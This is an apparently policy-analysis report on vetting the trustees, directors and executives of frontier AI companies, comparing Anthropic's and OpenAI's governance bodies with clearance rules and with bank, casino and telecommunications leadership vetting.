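The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in autumn 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four members. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy. Ben Bernanke formerly chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist. The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and a check on foreign ties would not reveal this.

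Anthropic's board picked the first trustees in 2023 after a year of searching and interviews. Anthropic said at the time that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and it has since added that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic". Trustees own no shares in the company. Nobody outside the trust and the company has to confirm an appointment.

The trust's power comes from a single special share, which lets it elect and remove the directors in four of the board's seven seats. By October 2026 it had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Chris Liddell, a White House official in President Trump's first term, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drugmaker Novartis, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a blog post based on the company's charter. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, Reuters reported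 in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and under the charter then in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees had the right to choose a majority of the board during those five months but did not do so.

Accounts differ on how much more the trustees can do. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), that they could block important company decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. In its share-offering filing, Anthropic denies that trustees have any authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Both accounts can be right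 if the trustees act through the directors they elect. The charter that loops examined gave the trust advance notice of certain steps, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, so the trustees would have time to press those directors to object.

Mowshowitz says Anthropic's founders can still overrule the trust if employees side with them, but he expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. An assessment of the trustees' importance made in 2026 may therefore be badly out of date ten years later.

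### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation with directors rather than trustees. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26 per cent of the main company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the sole right to appoint its directors. It can also remove them. On paper, the foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust because its authority covers every board seat.

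When OpenAI's restructuring closed, every foundation director, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The foundation was a weak check on the company because its directors were mostly overseeing themselves. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, asked for changes before they agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

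Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the main terms. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stays with the foundation and can order extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can observe all its meetings and receive the same information as its directors. The foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the chair, did not sit on the company's board. Jennings's office also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated a separate agreement that includes safety commitments and a promise that OpenAI will stay in the state.

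These terms cover the directors' powers and their access to information. Neither attorney general announced any check of the directors' backgrounds or foreign ties.

OpenAI's history also suggests that the right to appoint directors may give less control than it appears to. In the staff revolt that reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and the directors most concerned with safety then lost their seats. A foreign intelligence service that managed to gain control of a majority of the foundation's board would still have to contend with those employees.

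### Are trustees key management personnel?

This is a practical question for Anthropic because its main company was granted a facility clearance. Section 117.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a cleared company's list of key management personnel to include officials who have only "indirect" authority over its affairs.

Electing and removing most of a board looks like indirect authority over management. The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, which gives them influence even if the advice isn't binding. Section 117.7 also covers officials who hold stock in the company, and the trustees hold Anthropic's Class T stock, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's legal designers.

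It is unclear whether a trustee counts as an "official". A trustee holds no office at Anthropic, has no staff or budget there, and cannot sign anything on the company's behalf. Ordinary shareholders also elect directors, and they don't need clearances under the Pentagon's manual unless they also manage the facility. On this reading, trustees are an unusual kind of shareholder and would not need clearances either.

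The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 95.18 Key personnel*, adopted in 1997, explicitly names trustees. It applies to organisations that handle classified information under the commission's supervision, such as uranium enrichment companies, and lets their governing boards exclude "officers, directors, partners, regents, or trustees (designated by name)" from access to that information. This implies that trustees can otherwise count as key personnel. The Pentagon's manual used the same list until 2021, when a new rule replaced it with "officer, director, partner, or similar entity official".

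But the nuclear regulation does not bind AI companies, and it was probably written for trustees who govern the cleared organisation itself, as university trustees do. Anthropic's trustees sit outside the company and hold a share in it. DCSA could avoid the argument by treating the trust as an entity, because the standard exclusion resolution can name an entity as well as a person. DCSA might need a similar resolution for the founders' company, which has held 50.1 per cent of Anthropic's general vote since the listing.

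The rule would work oddly at OpenAI, where most foundation directors were also company directors but Kolter, the committee's chair, was not. If OpenAI Group holds a clearance, the directors on both boards are already on its list. The attorneys general wanted the chair to be independent of the company, so DCSA would have to reach him as an observer or through the foundation. It might then struggle to accept his exclusion, because the board would have to certify that he cannot harm the company's performance of classified contracts. He could delay a model the Pentagon is waiting for by halting its release, even for good reasons.

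Foreign trustees would raise a separate problem. A company must state on the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests whether any foreign person has the power, direct or indirect, to control the election or tenure of its directors. Suppose Corvane, the invented AI company, set up a trust like Anthropic's with one Canadian among five trustees. One trustee could not control an election alone, so Corvane could probably answer no. With three Canadians it would have to answer yes, and the government could treat the company as under foreign influence even if no foreigner owned shares for profit.

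### University regents and research trustees

American universities have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Some do classified research, but their governing boards consist of lawyers, donors and business people who meet a few times a year and do not need access to secret documents.

The University of Texas System offers a clear public example of an exclusion resolution. Its Board of Regents names the chancellor and a small group of senior officials as key management personnel, and states that they hold clearances or will apply for them. The board delegates all its duties for protecting classified information to this group. The resolution also lists the regents by name, including the chairman, and declares that they will not have access to classified information and cannot harm the university's classified work. Because the resolution names individuals, the board has to adopt a new version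 when its membership changes.

The delegation makes the exclusion plausible. The regents can still choose and dismiss the chancellor, but they have handed over every decision about classified material to people with clearances. The government accepts this even though DCSA warns that a university's chairman, or a quorum of its board, may need clearances. Johns Hopkins University went further and put its Applied Physics Laboratory, which does most of its defence work, into a separate company with its own board, much as Corvane did with Corvane Federal.

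Nonprofit defence research bodies are closer to ordinary contractors. RAND, MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation run government-sponsored research centres, and their trustees are the governing board of the organisation that holds the clearance. DCSA's usual requirement that a corporation's chair hold a clearance therefore fits them fairly easily. Former officials often sit on these boards. Michael Donley, a former secretary of the Air Force, has chaired the Aerospace Corporation, and Donald Kerr, who once ran the agency that operates US spy satellites, has chaired MITRE.

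| Body | Power over leaders | Who chooses its members | Position under the clearance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | The trustees, in consultation with the company | Unclear; exclusion is the likeliest result |
| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes all company directors | Its own board | Directors who sit on both boards are already on the company's list; the rest could be excluded with the foundation |
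| University of Texas regents | Appoint the chancellor | The governor, with the state senate's consent | Excluded by name |
| RAND, MITRE or Aerospace trustees | Appoint the president | The trustees | Chair normally cleared; others cleared or excluded |

The Texas example suggests that DCSA could exclude Anthropic's trustees without setting a precedent, and the agency is unlikely to insist on clearing them. The trustees have even less to do with classified work than the regents, who at least had duties to delegate.

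The precedent is much less reassuring about model weights. A regent can do little harm to a university's secret research if a resolution excludes them from classified information. The same resolution would not restrict what a trustee may learn about an AI company's weights, because the weights are unclassified.

### Why a foreign service might target trustees

A foreign intelligence service interested in Anthropic's leadership could study the company's four trustees instead of its thousands of employees. If the trust decides by simple majority, three trustees could choose most of the board. They would also choose their own successors, so a service that placed a few people on the trust might keep its influence after they left.

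All the trustees have careers elsewhere. They probably read trust papers on their own phones and laptops, or on ones that belong to a charity, think tank or university, and Anthropic's security staff are unlikely to have much control over those devices. A trustee who gets advance notice of a model transfer has information a thief would want, and may have had no counterintelligence briefing.

A corrupted trustee could achieve less. Directors of a listed company are public figures, so suddenly replacing several of them would attract attention from investors, journalists and staff. The new directors would still have to dismiss or persuade the chief executive before security changed, and the founders and employees could overrule the trust first. An intelligence service that wants the weights this year would do better to recruit an engineer.

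A more realistic danger is that trustees fail to act. Anthropic has said the trust could, for example, make sure leaders take "nation-state level security" seriously. A compromised trustee could argue against a candidate with security expertise or let a vacancy drag on, and neither would look suspicious. The trust left a board seat empty for at least five months in 2026, for ordinary reasons as far as anyone knows.

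Vetting the directors whom the trust chooses might therefore be more useful than vetting the trustees. Directors see more, meet more often and can question the head of security. Some also have foreign connections that DCSA already asks cleared companies about. Narasimhan, for example, heads a Swiss company, and the foreign-interests supplement for key managers covers that kind of role. The role is ordinary and public, and the form only lets officials consider it.

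### The independence objection

Anthropic and OpenAI set up these bodies partly because they expected their technology to create conflicts between money, safety and power. Some of those conflicts may involve the government, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude did. If the Pentagon had been able to reject trustees, the people responsible for holding Anthropic to its mission would have needed approval from the other side in the dispute.

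Officials could shift power at Anthropic by delaying a clearance, without refusing anyone. Clearance investigations can take months, and Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so a new trustee might spend most of a first term waiting. While the board seat was empty, Amodei's casting vote mattered more and the trust's power mattered less. A slow investigation of a trustee or director would have the same effect, and nobody could easily prove that the delay was deliberate.

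Over time, vetting would also fill the trust with people from the security agencies and their contractors. Shah's charity works with health ministries in many countries, so an investigator applying the foreign influence criterion could have to review hundreds of contacts with foreign officials. A foreign expert on AI safety could not normally get a clearance. A retired general or a former White House adviser would probably pass quickly, because investigators already know their history.

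Some critics think the security establishment has already gained influence over Anthropic without any vetting. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) focuses on Fontaine, who is also an executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private forum for politicians, executives and academics. It argues that the security establishment "didn't have to buy Anthropic to get a seat at the table". The evidence for influence is thin, since Fontaine is one of four trustees and cannot decide alone, and the article does not identify a decision he changed. But the concern is reasonable, and a government veto would make it much stronger.

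RAND has produced independent research for decades under cleared leaders, as supporters of vetting can point out. But its independence is mostly freedom to reach conclusions its sponsors dislike, and it has never had to decide whether its main customer may use a dangerous technology. After Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Defense Secretary ordered the Air Force to take custody of RAND's classified documents. The order was defensible, but RAND had limited room to argue with a sponsor that could cut it off from its own files.

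Officials could vet a trustee without having a veto, by telling the other trustees what they found and leaving the decision to them. The attorneys general already have a similar role at OpenAI, where they receive notice of governance changes and supervise the foundation's conduct but do not choose its directors. Vetting of this kind would expose a trustee's hidden debt to a foreign official without letting the White House remove a trustee it merely disliked. However, the other trustees might have to judge a warning without being allowed to see the evidence for it.

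For trustees, this seems a better trade-off than a clearance. They have little access to anything a clearance would protect, and the reason to have them is that neither the company nor the government appoints them.

### Former officials on AI boards

Companies often respond to security concerns by appointing people who used to have clearances. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, led the National Security Agency until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that June. When Anthropic's trust appointed Fontaine in 2025, Shah said Fontaine's "extensive national security experience" would help guide the company, according to Anthropic. Fontaine had worked at the State Department, on the National Security Council staff and for Senator John McCain. Constantin reports that Roy Blunt, a former senator, and David Cohen sit on Anthropic's national security advisory council.

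These people can be very useful. A former head of the National Security Agency knows how foreign services approach their targets, can tell whether a security report is evasive and knows whom to call in Washington. Few of a frontier developer's other directors have any of these skills.

A former official's past security investigation is weak evidence about their present circumstances. When the job ends, so do access to classified information, the automatic record checks and the duty to report foreign travel, bank accounts and friendships, unless the person keeps a clearance for other work. Under the contractor rules, someone who has gone more than two years without access has usually needed a new investigation before getting it back. Officials also made their earlier decision when the person was a public servant on a government salary, before they became a director of a company that negotiates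 with Gulf investment funds.

The years after government service can be riskier than the service itself, because former officials become consultants, join boards and accept speaking fees. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that more than 500 retired members of the US armed forces had taken jobs with foreign governments since 2015, many of them in the Gulf. Retired career officers such as Nakasone need official permission to take such jobs, but most former civilian officials do not.

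A past security clearance can make someone a target for recruitment, and it was partly why Kevin Mallory became one. He had held a Top Secret clearance as a CIA officer and left government service in 2012. By 2017 he was behind on his mortgage, and a Chinese recruiter contacted him on LinkedIn and introduced him to men who claimed to work for a Shanghai think tank. He sold them classified documents and was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

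Nothing public suggests that any former official on an AI company's board has done anything similar. Some may hold current clearances through other work. Stubbs, for instance, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and whose studies are often classified. But any such clearance would have been granted for that work, so Anthropic could not assume that the government had considered his role on the trust. An agency that had cleared him would also have no reason to tell the company if a problem arose later.

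Former officials can also remain loyal to the government they served. No clearance investigation would treat this as a problem, because investigators look for people who might favour a foreign government over their own. When OpenAI appointed Nakasone, Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance, called the decision a betrayal of the public. Even if he was wrong, a director might find it hard to refuse a request from former colleagues in the American government.

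## Ways to vet leaders without classified work

Many leaders of frontier AI companies have never held a security clearance. To vet all of them, a government would need a legal basis that doesn't depend on access to classified information. Current AI rules do not provide one. Bank supervisors, casino regulators and telecommunications reviewers have all vetted company leaders without relying on such access, and an AI regulator could borrow from each.

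### What current AI rules ask about staff and leaders

The European Union comes closest to requiring checks. Developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary code to comply with its AI Act. Companies that sign the code's security part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably get access to unreleased model weights, and on people with access to the systems that control who can reach the weights.

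The chapter's definition of insider threats begins with "senior management", but access rather than rank determines who is checked. A chief executive could probably get access by asking, so a strict reading would include her. Most directors and trustees could not, and they are not usually employees or contractors. The company also runs the checks itself and decides what they consist of.

Signatories must assign responsibility for risk to their leaders. The code treats it as enough for a board committee to oversee the company's risk management and for at least one senior executive who does not run research or products to monitor it. The code does not require anyone to check whether these people are suitable. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only this chapter.

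California's AI law, SB 53, sets its strictest requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish how they protect unreleased weights from tampering or transfer by "internal or external parties", according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Executives are internal parties, but a company can comply without checking anyone's background. It must report stolen weights to the state as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or another listed harm, so it might not have to report a director who secretly passed a model to a foreign government.

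President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Its only reference to insider risk concerns protecting the models while the government has access to them. The order does not cover developers' staff or leaders. It also states that nothing in the section on the voluntary process authorises compulsory licensing of new models. To license leaders instead, a president would almost certainly need Congress to pass a law.

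Three days later, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which offers willing companies help with security, including personnel vetting. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies until early October to develop partnerships with companies, and it doesn't limit the vetting to staff with access to model weights. A company could therefore ask for a check on its own chief executive, though none appears to have said it has done so.

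The weakness is that a chief executive with something to hide would not ask for a government check. A board could get round this by refusing to appoint anyone who would not agree to one. The directors of Corvane, the invented AI company, could do this even if it had no classified work, and they could apply the same rule to themselves. But the memorandum does not explain which records officials would search or what they could tell the board.

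Companies' own safety policies do little to vet leaders. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Eleven cover model weight security, and all twelve include some form of accountability, such as board oversight. None is known to promise an outside check on directors or executives. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had, or could request, access to systems that process weights. That group would normally include a chief executive.

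### RAND's proposals on personnel

Much of the current thinking on this subject goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in 2024. The study set out five security levels, from one that would stop an amateur to one that might stop a leading state's best hackers. It also covered spies who work through insiders. A recruiter can pretend to represent any cause, and so may persuade an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak will slow it down. Some spies reach senior posts, and the study's examples include Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of Israel's biological research institute, who passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

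RAND's newsletter listed steps companies could take immediately, including authorising fewer people to access the model weights and starting insider threat programmes. These are sensible, but restricting access does not address the risks posed by a director who never had access.

Progress since then is hard to measure because companies do not publish their security levels. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing the second level and moving towards the third. If so, few were close to the levels at which RAND expects government-style vetting.

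RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how to protect the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but a technique may be short enough to explain in a conversation. The report identifies 44 ways to steal one. The experts RAND consulted thought that methods that go through people were highly feasible even for the least capable thieves.

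The two highest levels of protection in the new study include "government-standard personnel vetting" and limits on researchers' travel and communication. According to the study, companies might not manage some of these measures without government help. The study describes what each level would take but does not recommend that any company adopt it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count executives among the people who carry critical knowledge in their heads, which is a better argument for vetting leaders than anything in the 2024 study. Their main remedy is to divide information so that few people know all of it, but a chief executive is likely to be one of those few.

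### Bank directors and senior managers

US bank regulators can stop a director or senior executive from taking up a post, but generally only if the bank is short of capital or its regulator has classed it as troubled. Congress gave them this power in 1989, during the savings and loan crisis. The bank must give notice at least 30 days before the appointment, and the candidate provides fingerprints and a personal and financial history. The regulator has up to 90 days to object on grounds of competence, experience, character or integrity, and the candidate can start if it does not.

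Appeals go to the agency that objected. At the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, the candidate or the bank has 15 days to ask the Comptroller to reconsider. The agencies publish little about how often they object, and a bank that learns its candidate will be rejected has a strong incentive to withdraw the notice before the agency objects.

Congress originally also applied the rule to new banks and banks with new owners, but dropped both groups in 1996. Healthy banks still face narrower checks. They need official consent to employ anyone convicted of a crime of dishonesty, and anyone who wants to buy control of a bank must notify the regulator, which investigates the buyer.

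Britain also vets the people who run healthy financial firms. Its Senior Managers Regime began in 2016, after a parliamentary inquiry found that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for the failures of the financial crisis and the rigging of interest rates. It now covers most financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority or, for the largest institutions, the Bank of England's regulatory arm must approve anyone before they take certain posts, including chief executive, finance chief, chair of the board and chairs of its main committees. Ordinary non-executive directors don't need approval, but the firm must still assess whether they are fit for the role.

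The regulators look at honesty, competence and financial soundness. By law they have had three months to decide, and in 2025 the government said it would cut this to two. A firm can fill an unexpected gap for up to 12 weeks without approval. Rejected applicants can take their case to the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the regulators. Formal refusals are rare, partly because firms tend to withdraw applications that are going badly.

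Each senior manager also has a written statement of their responsibilities. If something goes wrong in that area, the regulator can take action against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This part of the regime would suit AI companies particularly well, because a background check cannot catch a loyal executive who skips a security review to meet a launch date, but a regulator could ask that executive afterwards to justify the decision.

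Regulators approved Jes Staley's appointment as chief executive of Barclays in 2015 under the older system. In 2018 they fined him for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to ban him from senior financial jobs for letting Barclays send it a misleading letter about his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The friendship had begun years before his appointment. The Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in 2025, after he had left the bank. A regulator that relies on a company for information about its chief executive may learn the truth late.

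### Casino owners and key employees

Casino regulators investigate much more deeply, because organised crime once owned or skimmed money from many American casinos. Nevada may require officers, directors and key employees to prove that they are suitable, along with anyone who acquires more than ten per cent of a listed casino company's voting shares. Applicants give investigators access to their bank records, tax returns and business dealings, and investigators may travel abroad to check them. Applicants pay for the investigation, which can take many months.

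The state's Gaming Control Board investigates and makes a recommendation, and the Gaming Commission decides. If the board recommends refusal, the commission can grant the licence only by a unanimous vote. The burden of proof is on the applicant, and the courts cannot review a refusal. An applicant who expects a refusal needs the regulators' permission to withdraw.

New Jersey has used similar powers against founders and major owners. In 1980 it granted Caesars World a licence on condition that Clifford and Stuart Perlman, the brothers who led the company, gave up their roles. Regulators objected to their business dealings with people linked to organised crime. The brothers sold their shares, and the state's Supreme Court largely upheld the decision. In 1985 New Jersey refused a licence to Hilton, which had already built its casino in Atlantic City. Hilton sold the building to Donald Trump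 for $320 million.

Foreign business partners can also count against a casino company. New Jersey investigators objected to MGM's partner in Macau, Pansy Ho, because of her father's alleged links to organised crime, which he denied. In 2010 MGM agreed to give up its half of an Atlantic City casino rather than end the partnership. The regulators let it return four years later. An AI company might make the same choice if a regulator objected to a foreign partner who was paying for its data centres.

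Even this kind of investigation can miss serious allegations. In 2013 Massachusetts found Steve Wynn suitable to own a casino. In 2018 Wynn resigned from Wynn Resorts after the Wall Street Journal reported allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denied. The state's investigators concluded that senior executives had known of allegations and hidden them. In 2019 the regulators fined the company $35 million but let it keep its licence.

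### Telecommunications companies with foreign links

When a company with significant foreign ownership applies to carry international calls or land an undersea cable, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) usually refers the application to a committee widely known as Team Telecom. The Justice Department leads the committee, and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security are the other members. The committee collects identity details for the company's directors, senior officers and larger owners, and the Director of National Intelligence assesses any threat. Bank and casino regulators do not usually get such assessments.

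Since 2020 the committee has had 120 days for its first review, starting when it considers the company's answers complete, and another 90 if it needs them. It can recommend approval, refusal or approval with conditions, such as limits on who may access customer records. The FCC decides, and the company can appeal to a federal court.

In the best-known refusal, the FCC took almost eight years to turn down China Mobile's American subsidiary, which applied in 2011 and was refused in 2019. Between October 2021 and March 2022, the FCC withdrew permissions from the American arms of China Telecom and China Unicom and from two smaller Chinese-owned companies. Federal courts rejected the challenges. The FCC's decisions depended on Chinese state control of the companies, not any director's past, so appointing new directors would not have saved the permissions.

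### A design for AI companies

The table adapts each system to frontier developers. The details in it are suggestions, because no government has proposed exactly these arrangements.

| Design choice | Objection after a breach (US banks) | Approval of named leaders (British finance) | Full suitability licence (casinos) | Review of foreign ties (telecommunications) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | A serious theft or a failed security audit | Revenue and computing power above a set size | A licence to train the most capable models | A large foreign stake or foreign-funded data centre |
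| People covered | New directors and senior executives | Chief executive, chair, heads of security and research | All directors and executives, large owners and trustees | Directors, executives and large owners |
| Deciding body | Commerce Department | A specialist regulator | An independent commission | Commerce Department, advised by security agencies |
| Criteria | Competence and integrity | The same, plus clear responsibility for security | Sources of money, associates and character | Ties to foreign governments |
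| Appeal | A senior official in the same department | An independent tribunal | A court, on narrow grounds | A federal court |
| Consequence of refusal | The person cannot start | The company must propose someone else | The person leaves and sells, or the company loses its licence | Conditions on the deal, or no deal |

Suppose Corvane does no classified work and wants to promote its chief scientist, whose family owns a construction company abroad. Under the banking model, officials would review her only if Corvane had recently suffered a breach. Under the telecommunications model, they would review her only if Corvane had a foreign owner or met a similar trigger. In an ordinary year, both models would leave most leaders of frontier companies unreviewed.

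A casino-style investigation would examine her most thoroughly. Investigators would find out who owned shares in the family company, who its creditors were and which officials awarded its contracts. If a foreign intelligence service had bought into the business, they would have a fair chance of noticing. The investigation would take months and intrude heavily on her relatives' lives. Most of what investigators found would be harmless, and officials would still have to decide how much of it mattered.

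The British model would probably reveal less about her family but more about how she does her job. She may have overruled the security team as chief scientist, and the regulator could ask about that before approving her. The model would also suit the two foreigners on Corvane's board, because British regulators routinely approve foreign executives. An American equivalent could vet Demis Hassabis, who is British, on the same terms as Sam Altman.

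Vetting would cost little by the industry's standards. If ten developers each put forward 15 people and each investigation cost $500,000, the total would be $75 million. Anthropic has agreed to spend more than 1,600 times that amount with Google alone. A check on the scale of an ordinary clearance investigation would cost far less.

Delay would matter more. OpenAI had three chief executives in five days in November 2023, and a rule requiring approval before anyone started would have left the company without a legal leader during the crisis. Britain's 12-week allowance for temporary cover deals with most of this problem. The regulator could still quickly search criminal and intelligence records in the first few days.

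The law would have to provide for that search from the start, because without intelligence files a regulator could do little more than a careful board. But those files make appeals harder, because an applicant can't answer evidence that officials won't show her. One solution would be to let a security-cleared lawyer see the secret evidence and argue her case before the tribunal, as Britain does in some national security cases.

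In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) proposes standards for government reviews of AI models that would also suit reviews of leaders. Officials should publish their criteria, finish by a fixed date, give written reasons and allow an appeal to a different authority. If they miss the deadline, the model goes ahead unless they can point to a legal power to stop it. For leaders, this would mean that a late investigation ended in approval, so officials could not keep someone out of a job by doing nothing.

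The British approach seems the best starting point. It would need an added intelligence check and should cover only a few posts at each of the largest developers. The regulator could reserve casino-style investigations for owners whose money or connections it could not explain.

### Would licensing protect the incumbents?

The strongest argument against licensing leaders is that it would help existing companies. Their executives would probably keep their posts while regulators reviewed them, as generally happens when a government introduces licensing. A founder setting up a rival would have to wait for approval, pay lawyers and explain every foreign investor before the company had earned much money. Large companies also have staff who know the regulators and can help write the rules.

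Official approval could also become a selling point. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that being named a trusted partner of the US government can give an AI company an advantage in winning contracts. An approved chief executive could bring a similar benefit, and customers might avoid a start-up whose founder was still waiting for approval. Licensing could also protect chief executives from their own boards, which would have to find a replacement the regulator would accept.

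Banking provides some evidence, though it concerns regulation in general rather than the vetting of leaders. The number of new American banks fell from more than 100 a year before the financial crisis to almost none afterwards, and many bankers blamed tighter rules. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy alone would have caused at least three-quarters of the fall. Regulation may have caused some of the rest, and in AI a single new competitor could matter a great deal.

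How much licensing harmed newcomers would depend on the threshold. California's law combines computing power with $500 million in revenue, which spares most start-ups. Computing power alone would be a poor test. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's security chapter expected it to apply to five to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the EU's computing threshold. A start-up that expected to grow past the threshold could apply early, so that approval did not delay its next model.

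A revenue test could miss a young company that trains a very capable model before it has many customers. Its founders would be outside the scheme when a foreign intelligence service might find them easiest to approach. Officials could offer them the voluntary vetting in NSPM-11, at no charge, until their company reached the revenue threshold.

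## The power to grant or withdraw clearances as political pressure

Officials who can approve the leaders of AI companies can also refuse leaders they dislike. Since January 2025, the Trump administration has withdrawn clearances from political opponents and lawyers, and suspended those of a former official's colleagues. It has also pressured three technology companies by other means.

### Why a clearance is a strong lever

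Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Navy submarine base in Washington state, lost his job because the Navy refused him a clearance. He appealed to the board that reviews federal dismissals. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had refused the clearance, but not whether it had been right to. The Court relied partly on the president's constitutional power over the armed forces, and added that courts usually stay out of such matters unless Congress says otherwise. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, Fisher (2009) argues that the case was originally about what Congress had intended, and that executive officials have since cited it to claim almost unchecked presidential power.

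It is less clear whether someone can sue over a clearance that officials withdrew out of prejudice or to punish speech. Four months after Egan's case, the same court allowed a gay employee dismissed by the CIA to bring constitutional claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes the issue as a recurring source of confusion, and lower courts still disagree about it. In April 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a former Homeland Security employee's claim that his clearance had stalled because he had complained of disability discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). The judges did so even though they said that Egan limits what a court may review, not its power to hear the case.

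Only Egan lost his job when the Navy refused him a clearance. But when officials withdraw the clearance of a company's senior management official, the company can lose its facility clearance unless it replaces that person. An official who wants a chief executive removed therefore doesn't have to say so, because the board will probably act to save the company's contracts. An agency can also suspend someone's access in a day, while an appeal takes months, so a chief executive who eventually wins may already have lost the job.

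### How a contractor's employee can appeal

Contractors' employees have better appeal rights than Egan did because of a case brought by a company executive, William Greene. He was the general manager of an engineering company that made equipment for the Navy, which revoked his clearance in 1953 because of alleged Communist associations. The company had to let him go, and he ended up working as a draftsman. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that neither the president nor Congress had authorised the Defense Department to revoke his clearance without letting him question the witnesses against him. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that set up the present appeal system.

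Under the department's 1992 directive, an employee who faces refusal has 20 days to answer the written reasons. An administrative judge holds any hearing and decides the case. The losing side then has 15 days to appeal to a board of three judges, who accept no new evidence.

The judges who hear clearance cases work for the Defense Department, which may also be the company's customer. Eisenhower's order lets the head of a department deny a hearing by personally deciding that national security does not allow one, and that decision is conclusive. A case can lapse once the person no longer needs access, so a board that quickly replaces its chief executive to protect its contracts may also end the executive's appeal.

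### Revocations since 2025

Governments have used clearances against people they found inconvenient. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and later opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, the energy secretary cancelled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

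In August 2018 President Trump announced that he was revoking the clearance of a critic, the former CIA director John Brennan. In March 2025 he ordered every agency in a memorandum to revoke the clearances of a list of people that included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Most people on the list no longer needed classified information for their work, but Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents intelligence officers and whistleblowers, did. He had held a clearance for more than two decades, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) noted. In 2019 he had represented the whistleblower who complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine's president.

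Zaid sued, and on 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore his clearance. Ali wrote that the case involved "the government's retribution against a lawyer because he represented whistleblowers" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid's Clearance*, 2025). The ruling stops agencies from enforcing the memorandum against Zaid but does not guarantee him a clearance. The government promised to obey while it appealed, but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke the clearance again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*.

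The April 2025 memorandum on Christopher Krebs is closer to an AI company's situation. Krebs had led the federal cybersecurity agency until Trump dismissed him in November 2020 for saying that the presidential election had been secure. By 2025 he was a senior executive at SentinelOne, a listed cybersecurity company. The memorandum revoked his clearance and ordered a review of his conduct in government. It also suspended, pending a review, the clearances of other people at organisations associated with him, including SentinelOne, although nobody had accused them of anything.

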